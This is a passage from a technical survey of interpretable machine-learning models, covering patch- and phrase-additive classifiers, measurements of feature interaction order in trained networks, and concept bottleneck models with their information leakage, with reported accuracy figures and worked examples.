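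*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) removes connections from a vision transformer to produce the Hindered Transformer, a design closer to BagNet. In its basic form, the network processes each patch's embedding separately. A summary embedding collects information from the patches through attention, and the final class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. The model is still not strictly additive, because attention divides a fixed total among the patches. If a new object in one corner receives more attention, the contributions of all the other patches change.

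The larger version of the Hindered Transformer reached 75.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the highest-scoring class, against 83.6% for DeiT3-B, a comparable unrestricted transformer. It merged blocks of 2 by 2 neighbouring embeddings partway through, and without merging it reached 71.5%. In a smaller variant, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the averaging of each block with a learned operation on 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%. Both merging and the learned operation let more pixels interact before the model adds up the contributions.

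So far, the accuracy of patch-additive models depends heavily on the task. A strictly additive model nearly matches an unrestricted one on common chest X-ray findings. On ImageNet, even the Hindered Transformer, which allows some interaction through its attention weights, is 8.6 points behind.

### Groups chosen for each image

Fixed square patches may simply be the wrong units for many images. A model could instead choose which parts of an image to score together. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study models of the form

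f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) h(x_Gᵢ), summed over groups i,

where Gᵢ is a group of inputs, h scores the inputs in that group, and θᵢ(x) is a weight. They ask how well the resulting contributions, θᵢ(x) h(x_Gᵢ), predict what happens when one masks part of the input.

When all inputs are set to zero and some are then restored, the insertion error is the difference between the true change in the output and the summed contributions of all groups that lie entirely within the restored set. The paper adds up this error over every possible restored set and proves lower bounds on the total for models whose groups contain one input each.

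The smallest case of their argument is the function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at the input (1,1,1). If each input gets its own contribution, the lowest possible total error is 2. One choice that achieves this gives 1 to x₂ and 0 to the others. Restoring x₂ alone gives a true output of 0, and restoring all three inputs gives 2, but the contributions add up to 1 in both cases. If the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} each contribute 1 instead, the error is zero for all eight sets of restored inputs.

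You et al. computed the lower bounds for up to 20 inputs and conjecture that they grow exponentially. Part of that growth comes from the number of sets, which doubles with each added input. For their two-product function with 18 inputs, giving every input a contribution of zero produces a total insertion error of 128 across 262,144 sets, an average of about 0.0005 per set. The bounds therefore show that contributions from single inputs cannot be exact when inputs interact, but the typical error can still be tiny.

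They also prove that groups can bring the error to zero for any polynomial, with one group for each set of variables that the polynomial multiplies together. For the product of all d inputs, their proof uses a single group that contains every input, so the function is first-order in groups but still has order d in the original inputs. Grouping improved the fit by moving the interactions inside h, so they are no longer visible in the sum.

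Sum-of-Parts is a practical system that adds two trained modules to an existing network. One module chooses up to 20 groups of image patches. Each group contains about a fifth of the image's patches, which need not be neighbours. For each group, the existing network scores the image with everything outside the group masked. The other module assigns a weight to each group. On a version of ImageNet, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for a BagNet and 9.7% for the original network, a vision transformer.

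The groups are much larger than BagNet patches, since a fifth of a 224 by 224 image is about nine times the area of a 33 by 33 patch. There are also far more possible groups. An image with 14 by 14 patches has roughly 10⁴¹ possible groups of 39 patches.

The groups and weights also depend on the whole image, so changing a patch outside a group can change the group's contents or weight. The formula alone does not limit interactions. For example, if θ₁(x) = x₂ and h(x₁) = x₁, a term that appears to score only x₁ equals x₁x₂. You et al. tested whether the choice of groups reveals the class by training a network to predict the class from the groups' outlines alone. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance. This makes it less likely that the first module classifies the image by itself, but the groups still depend on patches outside them.

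### Adding up scores for phrases

Text classifiers can add up evidence from phrases in the same way. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, built one called Aug-GAM with the help of BERT, an early language model. They split a text into overlapping short phrases and passed each phrase through BERT separately to get an embedding φ(phrase). The classifier's score is

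Σ w · φ(phrase), summed over all phrases in the text,

plus a constant. This has the same form as a BagNet, with phrases in place of patches. Because BERT processes each phrase without the rest of the text, phrases cannot interact. If the phrases have at most three words, the model has order at most three in words.

Singh and colleagues compared it with a version that used only single words and with a BERT model trained on each task, which received the whole text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly.

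| Task | Single words | Short phrases | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86.4 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 76.8 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 81.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 87.2 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

The phrase model was 4 to 6 points less accurate than the unrestricted one. Using phrases instead of single words closed between a third and just over half of the gap between the single-word model and the unrestricted one. Phrases let the model score "not good" as one unit. But a model limited to three-word phrases would still miss the connection between "not" and "good" in "not a very good film", because no three-word phrase contains both.

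Short phrases are easier to check exhaustively than BagNet's image patches, which can take far too many forms to list. After training, Singh and colleagues can replace BERT with a dictionary that stores the score of each known phrase. The training tweets contain about 323,000 different phrases of one to three words, which a program can easily list and sort by score.

However, the dictionary covers only phrases from the training data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases, and 89% of the three-word phrases in the training tweets occur only once, so new tweets will contain many that are missing from the dictionary. The model can score these with BERT, but then its predictions again depend on a network that nobody has fully checked. If it ignores them instead, the dictionary and the constant are the entire model.

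## Interaction orders measured in trained networks

Most networks have no built-in limit on interactions, so researchers have to measure them. Brendel and Bethge's masking test can reveal that distant squares of an image interact, but not how many squares take part. Finding the exact order with the masking decomposition requires the network's output for every subset of the units, which is feasible for ten units but not for a hundred. Researchers therefore use few units, sample the subsets, or assume that most joint effects are close to zero. They also use the word "order" for two different quantities.

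### Interacting units and context units

The interaction order defined at the start counts the units that interact. In 2020, Quanshi Zhang's group proposed a measure called the multi-order interaction, which always tests just two units. Its order is the number of other units that stay unmasked during the test, known as the context. If f(S) is the output when only the units in S are unmasked, the multi-order interaction of units i and j with c context units is

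I_c(i,j) is the average of [f(S ∪ {i,j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)] over all sets S of c other units.

The bracket is the four-part difference D again, computed in the context S. With n units, c runs from 0 to n − 2.

Suppose a model has 100 units, each set to 0 if masked and 1 otherwise, and outputs x₁x₂. The bracket for units 1 and 2 is then 1 in every context, so I_c(1,2) is 1 for every c from 0 to 98. The model has interaction order two, but its multi-order interaction is as strong at order 98 as at order 0.

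Deng and colleagues (2021) measured I_c in image classifiers, with patches as units, and in small networks for tabular data, with 12 or 10 columns as units. For each order, they averaged the absolute value of I_c over pairs and inputs to get a strength. The strength was usually high when the context contained fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the units, and low when it contained about half. High orders were stronger in the tabular networks than in the image classifiers.

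In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the same U-shaped curve in vision transformers, in language models such as BERT, and in networks that recognise 3D shapes from sets of points. The curve appeared early in training and hardly changed afterwards. They also trained networks to rely on particular orders. Networks that relied on small contexts did better on new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, while those that relied on large contexts fitted their training data better.

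### What the U-shaped curve can show

A model in which units interact only in pairs has a flat curve, because a pair's joint effect is the same in every context. The U-shape is therefore evidence that at least three units interact, but interactions among three are enough to produce it. Suppose there are 12 units, every pair has a joint effect of 1, and every triple has one of −0.2. In a context of c units, a pair's bracket is 1 − 0.2c, because each context unit adds one triple. The bracket falls from 1 in the empty context to 0 with five context units and −1 with ten. Its absolute value is high at both ends and zero in the middle, even though no more than three units interact.

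Pairs may still interact when half the input is visible, even if the measured interaction is weak at middle orders. The formula averages effects over contexts before the absolute value is taken, so positive and negative effects cancel. With 12 units, each pair has one empty context and one full context but 252 contexts of size five, which allows much more cancellation.

Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck by this number of contexts. They assume that the training signals for a pair average to zero across contexts, and prove that the signal for order c is then proportional to

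(n − c − 1) / √(number of contexts of size c).

For 100 units, this makes the signal at middle orders more than 10¹⁴ times weaker than at order zero, far below the measured values. To match the measured curves, the paper replaces n with a much smaller number, on the grounds that networks learn highly redundant features. The theory accounts for the general shape of the curves, but the close fit depends on this adjustment.

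### Ten patches or ten words at a time

Other work by Zhang's group uses "order" for the number of interacting units. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's output on masked versions of an input as a sum of AND and OR interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect when all of its units are present, as in the masking decomposition, while an OR interaction does so when at least one is present. The method divides the output between the two kinds to minimize the total size of all effects.

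Allowing OR interactions can greatly shorten the list of interactions. An OR of ten units is a single OR term, but writing it with only AND terms takes 1,023 of them, one for every non-empty subset. The highest order is ten either way, because one of those AND terms joins all ten units.

Cheng and colleagues used ten units per input. For images, they divided the values in an early layer of the network into a grid of 8 by 8 patches and chose ten at random from the central 36. For sentences, they chose ten words at random, leaving out punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). They then ran the network on every combination of masked and unmasked units, leaving the rest of the input unchanged.

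To make overfitting easier to see, Cheng and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels, including 5% of those in a set of bird photographs. They found that while the network did about equally well on training and test data, the total strength of its interactions mostly declined with order. Once it began to overfit, doing increasingly better on the training data than on the test data, the new interactions were mostly of middle order. Low-order interactions also carried over better from training to test inputs.

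Ten units leave most possible interactions unmeasured. A particular set of five central patches falls entirely within the ten chosen ones in only about one draw in 1,500. The patches that always stay in place also affect the results. If m(T) is the full joint effect of a set T, the experiment measures

Σ m(T ∪ R), summed over all sets R of units that always stay in place.

When 54 of the 64 patches are always present, an apparent interaction between two patches could be a joint effect of as many as 56. The same problem occurs in text. Many standard stopword lists include "not", so a study that doesn't mask stopwords never masks "not" in "not a good film". The word "good" then seems to lower the score on its own, and its interaction with "not" doesn't appear.

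### SPEX: a search among hundreds of words

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for interactions among up to about a thousand units, with no need to try every combination. They write the output on masked inputs as a Fourier transform:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T of units,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of units in T that are unmasked. Masking or restoring any unit in T flips the sign of the term for T. If each unit is masked with probability one half, independently of the others, these terms are those of the functional ANOVA, and F(T)² is the variance of the term for T. The largest set with a non-zero F(T) therefore gives the interaction order on the masked versions of that input.

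SPEX relies on two properties that earlier studies had reported for neural networks. The transform is sparse, meaning that nearly all the numbers F(T) are close to zero, and it has low degree, meaning that the large ones belong to small sets. The search has three steps:

1. Run the model on batches of masks with a structure that sorts the Fourier terms into bins. The outputs reveal only the sum in each bin, but because few terms are large, many bins contain just one large term.
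2. Repeat each batch with certain units switched between masked and unmasked. A term changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched units, so the pattern of signs identifies the set.
3. Decode the signs with an error-correcting code, a method developed to repair damaged digital messages. Subtract the terms found so far from the other bins, and look again for bins with one large term.

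Kang and colleagues note that the units can have any granularity, such as tokens, sentences or image patches. They used words for film reviews and for DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that often require counting or arithmetic. They used sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A small BERT-type model classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, answered the questions.

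In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that credit words separately give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, whereas SPEX finds the interaction between them. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept about 82 terms on average. Those terms explained 71% of the variance in the model's output across random masks, compared with 59% for the best additive model of single words. For shorter inputs, Kang and colleagues also fitted models with every term up to a given order. The table shows the share of the variance each model explained; a dash means that fitting took too much computation.

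| Task and units | Units per input | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |

The sentiment of a short review depends almost entirely on single words and pairs of words. On HotpotQA, interaction terms of up to four sentences still leave 16% of the variance unexplained, even though a sentence is a much larger unit than a word. The task evidently matters a great deal, because a question that needs facts from several sentences makes those sentences interact.

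These results are weaker evidence that large interactions are absent. Kang and colleagues set the decoder to recover sets of up to about five units, so SPEX was unlikely to find larger ones. On DROP, SPEX explained 48% to 67% of the variance, depending on text length. The remaining variance could come from larger sets or from many small effects that the search missed.

Each random mask hides about half of the units. If a model changed its behaviour only when 20 particular words were all present, only about one random mask in a million would leave all 20 visible. A test with 10,000 masks, the number Kang and colleagues used, would have about a 1% chance of including such a mask.

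### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a pattern in the results. When a set of units had one of the largest Fourier terms, the sets made by removing one unit usually did too. On average, this held for more than 80% of these smaller sets in film reviews and in a task of matching images with captions.

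ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains a simpler model, made of many small decision trees, to predict the outputs. Such trees learn nested interactions well from few examples. A known formula then converts the trees into Fourier terms. About 200 terms were enough for the reviews and the captions. The units in the caption task were words and 48 image patches, so an interaction could join a word to part of a picture.

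Some of this nesting comes from the Fourier transform itself. A product of five units that are 0 or 1 has a single term in the masking decomposition, but 32 Fourier terms of equal size, one for each subset of the five. Large Fourier terms for the smaller sets therefore don't show that those sets have any effect without the remaining units. Butler and colleagues also tested artificial functions made of ten random Fourier terms, each for a set of five units, with no terms for smaller sets. Their trees performed poorly on these functions, so ProxySPEX could miss such an interaction in a real model.

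Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads, the components inside a network that move information between tokens. They switched off different combinations of 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the model's accuracy on history questions in the last three layers than in the first three.

### Text with a limit on its interactions

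A different approach is to limit the interactions in the data and see how well an ordinary network predicts it. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) did this with tokens as units. Their "clones" of a collection of texts imitate the originals but contain interactions only up to a set order.

The first step in making a clone was to train a simplified transformer to predict a hidden token from the others. Its attention weights depend only on the positions of the tokens. With one layer, the score for each possible value of the hidden token is a sum of contributions from single other tokens, so the interactions are of order two, counting the hidden token. The model squares its values between layers, which turns sums over single tokens into sums over pairs, then over sets of four, and so on. With n layers, a term can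 combine up to 2^(n−1) other tokens with the hidden one, so the highest order is 2^(n−1) + 1.

Rende and colleagues tested networks of different depths on artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens. A one-layer network did as well as the best possible model of order two, and a two-layer network did as well as the best possible model of order three. A three-layer network, which allows orders up to five, captured the full interaction.

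They then trained models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. These models allow interactions up to order 3, 9 and 33, respectively. Starting from 620 real passages of 128 tokens, they used each model to replace tokens one at a time, going through every passage 20 times, to produce a clone of the data. They made a fourth clone with an ordinary BERT-type model, which has no set limit on interaction order. The clone of order 3 contains phrases that make sense only locally, such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

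Finally, they trained a four-layer BERT-type model on the original stories and measured its prediction error, or loss, on the clones. The four losses were nearly the same for about the first 6,000 training steps. On the clone of order 3, the loss changed little after 10,000 steps. On the clone of order 9, it fell clearly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then levelled off. On the clone of order 33 and the one without a limit, it was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-type model, trained to predict the next token, stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps but kept improving on the higher-order ones.

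Rende and colleagues conclude that transformers learn low-order interactions first and higher-order ones later. The results fit this account but do not give the interaction order of the BERT-type model itself. Higher-order clones also resemble real stories more closely overall, so a model that keeps improving on real stories should keep improving on these clones too. The limits are also not quite exact, because Rende and colleagues rescaled the values inside the simplified transformers to make training more stable, and this can introduce interactions of higher order than the formula allows.

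Interactions of the same order can also cover very different amounts of text. Rende and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens for TinyStories but only 500 for a second experiment on Wikipedia articles. Their tokenizer starts from 256 single bytes, so a vocabulary of 500 leaves room for fewer than 250 longer pieces. An interaction of three tokens might join three whole words in a story but only parts of one or two words in an article.

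### Comparing the measurements

In the curves from Zhang's group, middle orders are weak in the multi-order studies but dominate what networks learn when they overfit. Simple random noise can produce both patterns, so the two results are compatible. Suppose an input has ten units, and independent noise is added to the output for each of its 1,024 masked versions. The multi-order interaction averages this noise over contexts, so its typical size with four context units is only about an eighth of its size with none or all eight. The masking decomposition gives the opposite pattern when the strengths of all sets of each size are added up, because there are far more sets of middle size. The total is largest for sets of six units.

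The studies also mask units in different ways. Deng and colleagues replaced image patches with an average colour, Cheng and colleagues set values inside the network to zero, and Kang and colleagues replaced words with a marker for an unknown token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explanation methods to such choices and recommend that researchers always report them. Two measured orders could therefore differ because of the masking, the task or the network, as well as the units.

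Isolating the effect of the units would require measuring the same model on the same inputs at two granularities, which none of these studies does. The closest case is in the SPEX experiments, which tested Llama-3.2-3B with words as units on DROP and sentences as units on HotpotQA. For inputs of 32 to 63 units, terms of order one and two together explained 53% of the variance with words and 59% with sentences. But the questions and texts also differed, so this small gap is weak evidence about the effect of the units.

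The merging formula implies that if masking a sentence has the same effect as masking all of its words, the order on any HotpotQA input must be at least as high in words as in sentences. The formula does not determine how much higher, or how the variance divides among the orders. In principle, one could fit a model of the joint effects of words and add them up to get the effects of sentences. However, the fit would have to hold for masks that hide whole sentences, and random masking of words rarely produces these. A ten-word sentence disappears completely in only about one mask in a thousand.

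## Classifiers that add up learned concepts

Patches, words and sentences are pieces of the raw input. A classifier can also add up evidence from properties it computes from the input, such as whether a bird has striped wings. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design most such classifiers follow. An encoder g turns an input x into a list of scores, one for each concept people have named in advance. A head f then predicts the answer from these scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

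The training examples are labeled with the concepts as well as the answer. Users can correct a concept's score and see how the prediction changes. For example, if a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays mistakes a blemish for a bone spur, a radiologist can set the "bone spur" score to zero.

Koh and colleagues also built a concept model for CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its 112 concepts are yes-or-no properties, such as having black wings, and its head is linear. The score for a species is

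s = b + Σ wᵢ gᵢ(x), summed over concepts i,

where the constant b and the weights wᵢ depend on the species. The model is therefore first-order in concepts. With the encoder and the head trained separately, it classified 76.0% of test images correctly. Training the two together raised this to 80.1%, against 82.5% for a standard network trained without concepts.

The concept labels made it easier for an additive head to succeed. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority answer for its species, which means each species has a single list of 112 answers. If no two species share a list, a head can count how many of a bird's concepts match each list, and the right species always gets the highest count as long as the encoder makes no mistakes. Counting matches is additive, so in that case interactions between concepts could help only where the encoder's scores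 were wrong.

### From concepts back to pixels

Adding up concepts does not limit the interaction order in pixels, because each concept can depend on the whole image. Suppose every pixel is either dark or bright, and a concept is 1 when an odd number of pixels are bright. A head that outputs this concept's score has order one in concepts, but its order in pixels equals the number of pixels. The largest BagNet patches limit the order to 3,267 colour values, while a concept model that receives a 448 by 448 image is limited only by the image's 602,112 colour values.

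Like overlapping patches, concepts share pixels, so the merging formula does not apply to them. Since any function is additive in some set of features, we learn little from a first-order head until we know how the encoder computes its concepts.

### One family of models on several kinds of units

In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) fitted models of order one and two to several kinds of units and compared them with unrestricted networks on the same inputs. Their first-order model is a generalized additive model. Some earlier versions trained a separate network for each unit's curve. A Neural Basis Model instead trains one small network that outputs 100 basis curves h₁, …, h₁₀₀, and builds the curve for unit i as a weighted sum of them:

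fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ aᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ), summed over k from 1 to 100.

Sharing the basis curves reduces the number of parameters but adds no interactions, since each curve takes a single unit as input. The second-order model adds a function for every pair of units, each built from 200 shared functions of two variables.

The encoder for bird photographs works in three steps:

1. A ResNet-50 processes the image up to its last pooling layer, which gives 2,048 features at each position of a 14 by 14 grid.
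2. At each position, linear classifiers score combinations of a body part and a property, such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak. These classifiers learned from CUB photographs in which people had marked the positions of 15 body parts.
3. For each combination, the encoder keeps the highest score anywhere on the grid, which gives 278 concept scores per image.

The last step, taking the highest score, is an interaction between positions. If one leg gives a high score for "orange legs", a second orange leg elsewhere adds nothing. If the score at each of the 196 positions were 0 or 1, taking the highest would be an OR, which has order 196 in positions.

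Radenovic and colleagues used the same 278 concepts for two sets of bird photographs, CUB and the bird section of iNaturalist. CUB has about 30 training images per species, while the iNaturalist section has 1,486 species with about 280 images each. Two other tasks use no learned encoder. In one, the model uses 54 columns of a table to predict which of seven types of tree dominates a small plot of forest. In the other, it uses 146,016 word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more, to assign an article to one of 20 newsgroups.

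The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

| Task | Units | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 278 learned concepts | 76.8 | 77.7 | – | 76.8 |
| iNaturalist birds | the same 278 concepts | 42.3 | 46.8 | – | 45.8 |
| Forest cover | 54 table columns | 73.7 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
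| Newsgroups | 146,016 word counts | 84.5 | – | – | 84.9 |

On CUB, the first-order model matches the unrestricted network, but on the forest data it scores 23 points lower. A third-order model closes nearly all of that gap, but Radenovic and colleagues don't consider functions of three units interpretable because they are too hard to visualise.

The first-order figures may be slightly too low because every class uses the same curves with its own weights, whereas an additive model could have a different curve for each class. Learning five sets of basis curves instead of one raised the accuracy on the forest data by less than a point.

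The unrestricted network can represent anything the second-order model can, yet it scored lower on both bird datasets, so it evidently learned less well from the available examples. Its accuracy is therefore not an upper limit either. Whether the second-order model appears less accurate can also depend on which unrestricted model it is compared with. In predicting California house prices, the second-order model had a typical error of about $47,800, which was lower than the neural network's $50,100 but higher than the $44,300 of another unrestricted model, made of many decision trees.

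Results on the remaining datasets vary in the same way. The first-order model already predicted loan repayment better than the unrestricted network (AUROC 0.805 against 0.794). In detecting household objects from 2,618 concepts, the second-order model matched the unrestricted network, while the first-order model did worse. For eight further tabular datasets, Radenovic and colleagues compared only restricted models. Adding pairs improved results on all six that were small enough for the second-order model, most clearly in recognising Higgs bosons from collision data, where the error rate fell from 29.7% to 25.5%.

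### What the contrast between tasks can show

Learned concepts plausibly need fewer interactions than raw table columns, because the encoder has already combined the pixels. The comparison cannot establish this, however, because the tasks differ as well as the inputs. Learned concepts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a first-order model to do well. The newsgroup model has no learned encoder and still loses only half a point at order one, while the iNaturalist model uses the same concepts as the CUB model and loses 3.6 points.

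The amount of data may explain part of the difference between the two sets of birds. The 278 concepts form 38,503 pairs, and 30 images per species is little data for learning how pairs interact. An interaction could therefore be real without improving the accuracy of a model trained on CUB.

Isolating the effect of the representation would require fitting models of each interaction order to the same photographs, described once in pixels and once in concepts. Radenovic and colleagues leave models of raw pixels to future work. Their comparison also covers only the head. The restricted and unrestricted models receive the same 278 scores, so both lack any detail that the encoder discards.

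### When scores carry more than their names suggest

A score for a concept such as "striped wings" may also carry information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrate leakage with a toy experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Each example is a point in a plane, described by two features, and belongs to exactly one of three concepts. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label whose boundary cuts across the concepts. They first trained an encoder to recognise the concepts, without using the task labels, and then trained networks to predict the label from different inputs.

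| Input | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Learned concept scores | 95.9% |
| Learned concept scores squeezed between 0 and 1 | 89.5% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

A network given only the true concepts gets a quarter of the points wrong, so the 95.9% does not show that the three concepts nearly determine the label. The learned scores do better because they carry more information than the concepts they are named after. Each score reflects both which side of a concept's boundary a point is on and how far away it is, so the three scores together nearly determine the point's position in the plane.

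Leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. In a set of handwritten digits with no fours or fives, the concepts "is a four" and "is a five" are false for every image, so they carry no information about whether a digit is odd, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Yet when Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network on the learned scores for these two concepts, it reached 69%. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that one cannot simply read such a score as the probability that a concept is present.

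Leakage can also hide interactions. Let a be 1 if a bird has striped wings and b be 1 if it has an orange beak, and suppose the score for "striped wings" is 0.8a + 0.1b. If we count scores above 0.5 as "yes", the encoder recognises striped wings perfectly. But the score has four possible values, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it reveals both properties. A curve that gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 at these values computes the exclusive-or of a and b. The model is then first-order in its scores but second-order in the two properties, and a plot of the curve would be labelled only "striped wings".

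The bird models in Radenovic and colleagues' Neural Basis study may depend on extra information of this kind. If the concept scores were always 0 or 1, a straight line would describe each concept's contribution as well as any curve. Replacing lines with curves raised accuracy on CUB from 74.5% to 76.8%, so the head uses finer differences between scores. Those differences may reflect only how clearly a property shows in the photograph, or they may carry information about other properties.

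One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the head, as in the hard concept bottleneck models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Rounding removes the graded information, but many yes-or-no answers together can still reveal a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts, each by splitting the space of digit images in two at random. The yes-or-no labels predicted whether a digit was even with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for the graded scores.

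### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an accurate concept model often needs some leakage, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, if nobody has labelled "scales", the remaining concepts may not be enough to recognise a reptile, and the missing information has to reach the head in some other way.

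On this account, leakage is benign if the model's internal representation of the concepts meets two conditions. It must contain all the information in the input about the answer that the named concepts leave out. It must also keep the information about each named concept in a separate part, so that a user can correct one concept without destroying the rest of the information. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after the true concept values replace the predicted ones.

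The main test uses CUB with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts classified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and recognised the 22 named concepts almost as well. Both models have linear heads, so their weights can be compared directly. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species. The overlap between two training runs of the restricted model was only slightly higher, at 4.5.

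This is good evidence that users can still correct a model that leaks, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain its predictions. The model is first-order in 522 units, and only 22 of them have names. The 500 unnamed units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain, even if each has a small weight, and a comparison of the five largest weights leaves most of them out.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers it a legitimate concern that leakage may let a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data, and does not try to refute it.

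### Choosing a short list of concepts

Newer methods find concepts without human labels. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from a trained network, which they leave unchanged, and a sparse autoencoder that offers thousands of features of that network as candidate concepts. They also train an unrestricted classifier, called the teacher, on the network's output. AnyBottle then builds a linear model by adding one concept at a time:

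1. Find the examples on which the linear model differs most from the teacher.
2. Find the parts of those examples that matter to the teacher but not to the linear model, and make a shortlist of features that are active there.
3. Add the feature from the shortlist that best accounts for the remaining difference, then retrain the linear model.

The concepts are named only after selection. For images, an automated system proposes the names, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check them.

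On average across six image datasets, AnyBottle selected 145 concepts and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. To sort news stories by topic, it used about 94 concepts, compared with more than 31,000 for a linear model of all the active features. It classified 90.4% of the stories correctly, compared with 90.5% for the teacher. Images of skin lesions were harder. AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy on them and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

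People can realistically check a list of 100 concepts by hand. But the concepts come from a network that has already combined information from across the input. The teacher relies on the same network, so the comparison again leaves out any loss in the encoder. AnyBottle also reproduces the teacher's mistakes, because it selects concepts by how well they agree with the teacher.

Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number. They found that versions with discrete concept values usually needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that graded values carry some information beyond whether a concept is present, although part of that information may be how strongly the concept appears.

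AnyBottle has an optional mode that breaks additivity by adding up concepts in a fixed sequence and stopping once the model's confidence is high enough. Whether a later concept contributes depends on the earlier ones, so the concepts interact even though the model only adds them. For one photograph of a gorilla, two concepts brought the confidence above 90%, while a difficult photograph of a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%.

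A short list of concepts does not always help the people who see it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports on 705 people who classified emails or birds, most of them with help from a linear model of six concepts. People who judged whether emails were fraudulent were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant.

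When the model's answer was wrong, showing people the concepts raised their accuracy from 55% to 68%, though the difference was barely significant. Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and change the scores to see what happens.

### A language model that adds up concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied a similar design to text generation. Their model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. It uses more than 33,000 known concepts, which have names and training labels, and about three times as many unknown concepts, which it learns without labels.

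Steerling generates text by filling in missing tokens. For each one, the network computes an internal state h, a list of numbers that summarises the surrounding text. It then splits h into a part for known concepts, a part for unknown concepts and a residual ε, which is whatever the other two leave over. The score for a candidate token y is

Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y,

where kᵢ and uⱼ are the strengths of the known and unknown concepts, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the directions that represent them, and W_y holds the weights for token y. The model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so each score is a sum of at most 160 concept contributions and the residual's.

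This sum is exact for any choice of concepts, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. The size of the residual's contribution is more informative. Ignoring signs, concepts account for 87.6% of the total on average, and the residual accounts for the remaining eighth or so. The 87.6% includes both known and unknown concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual in a smaller model, but the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual.

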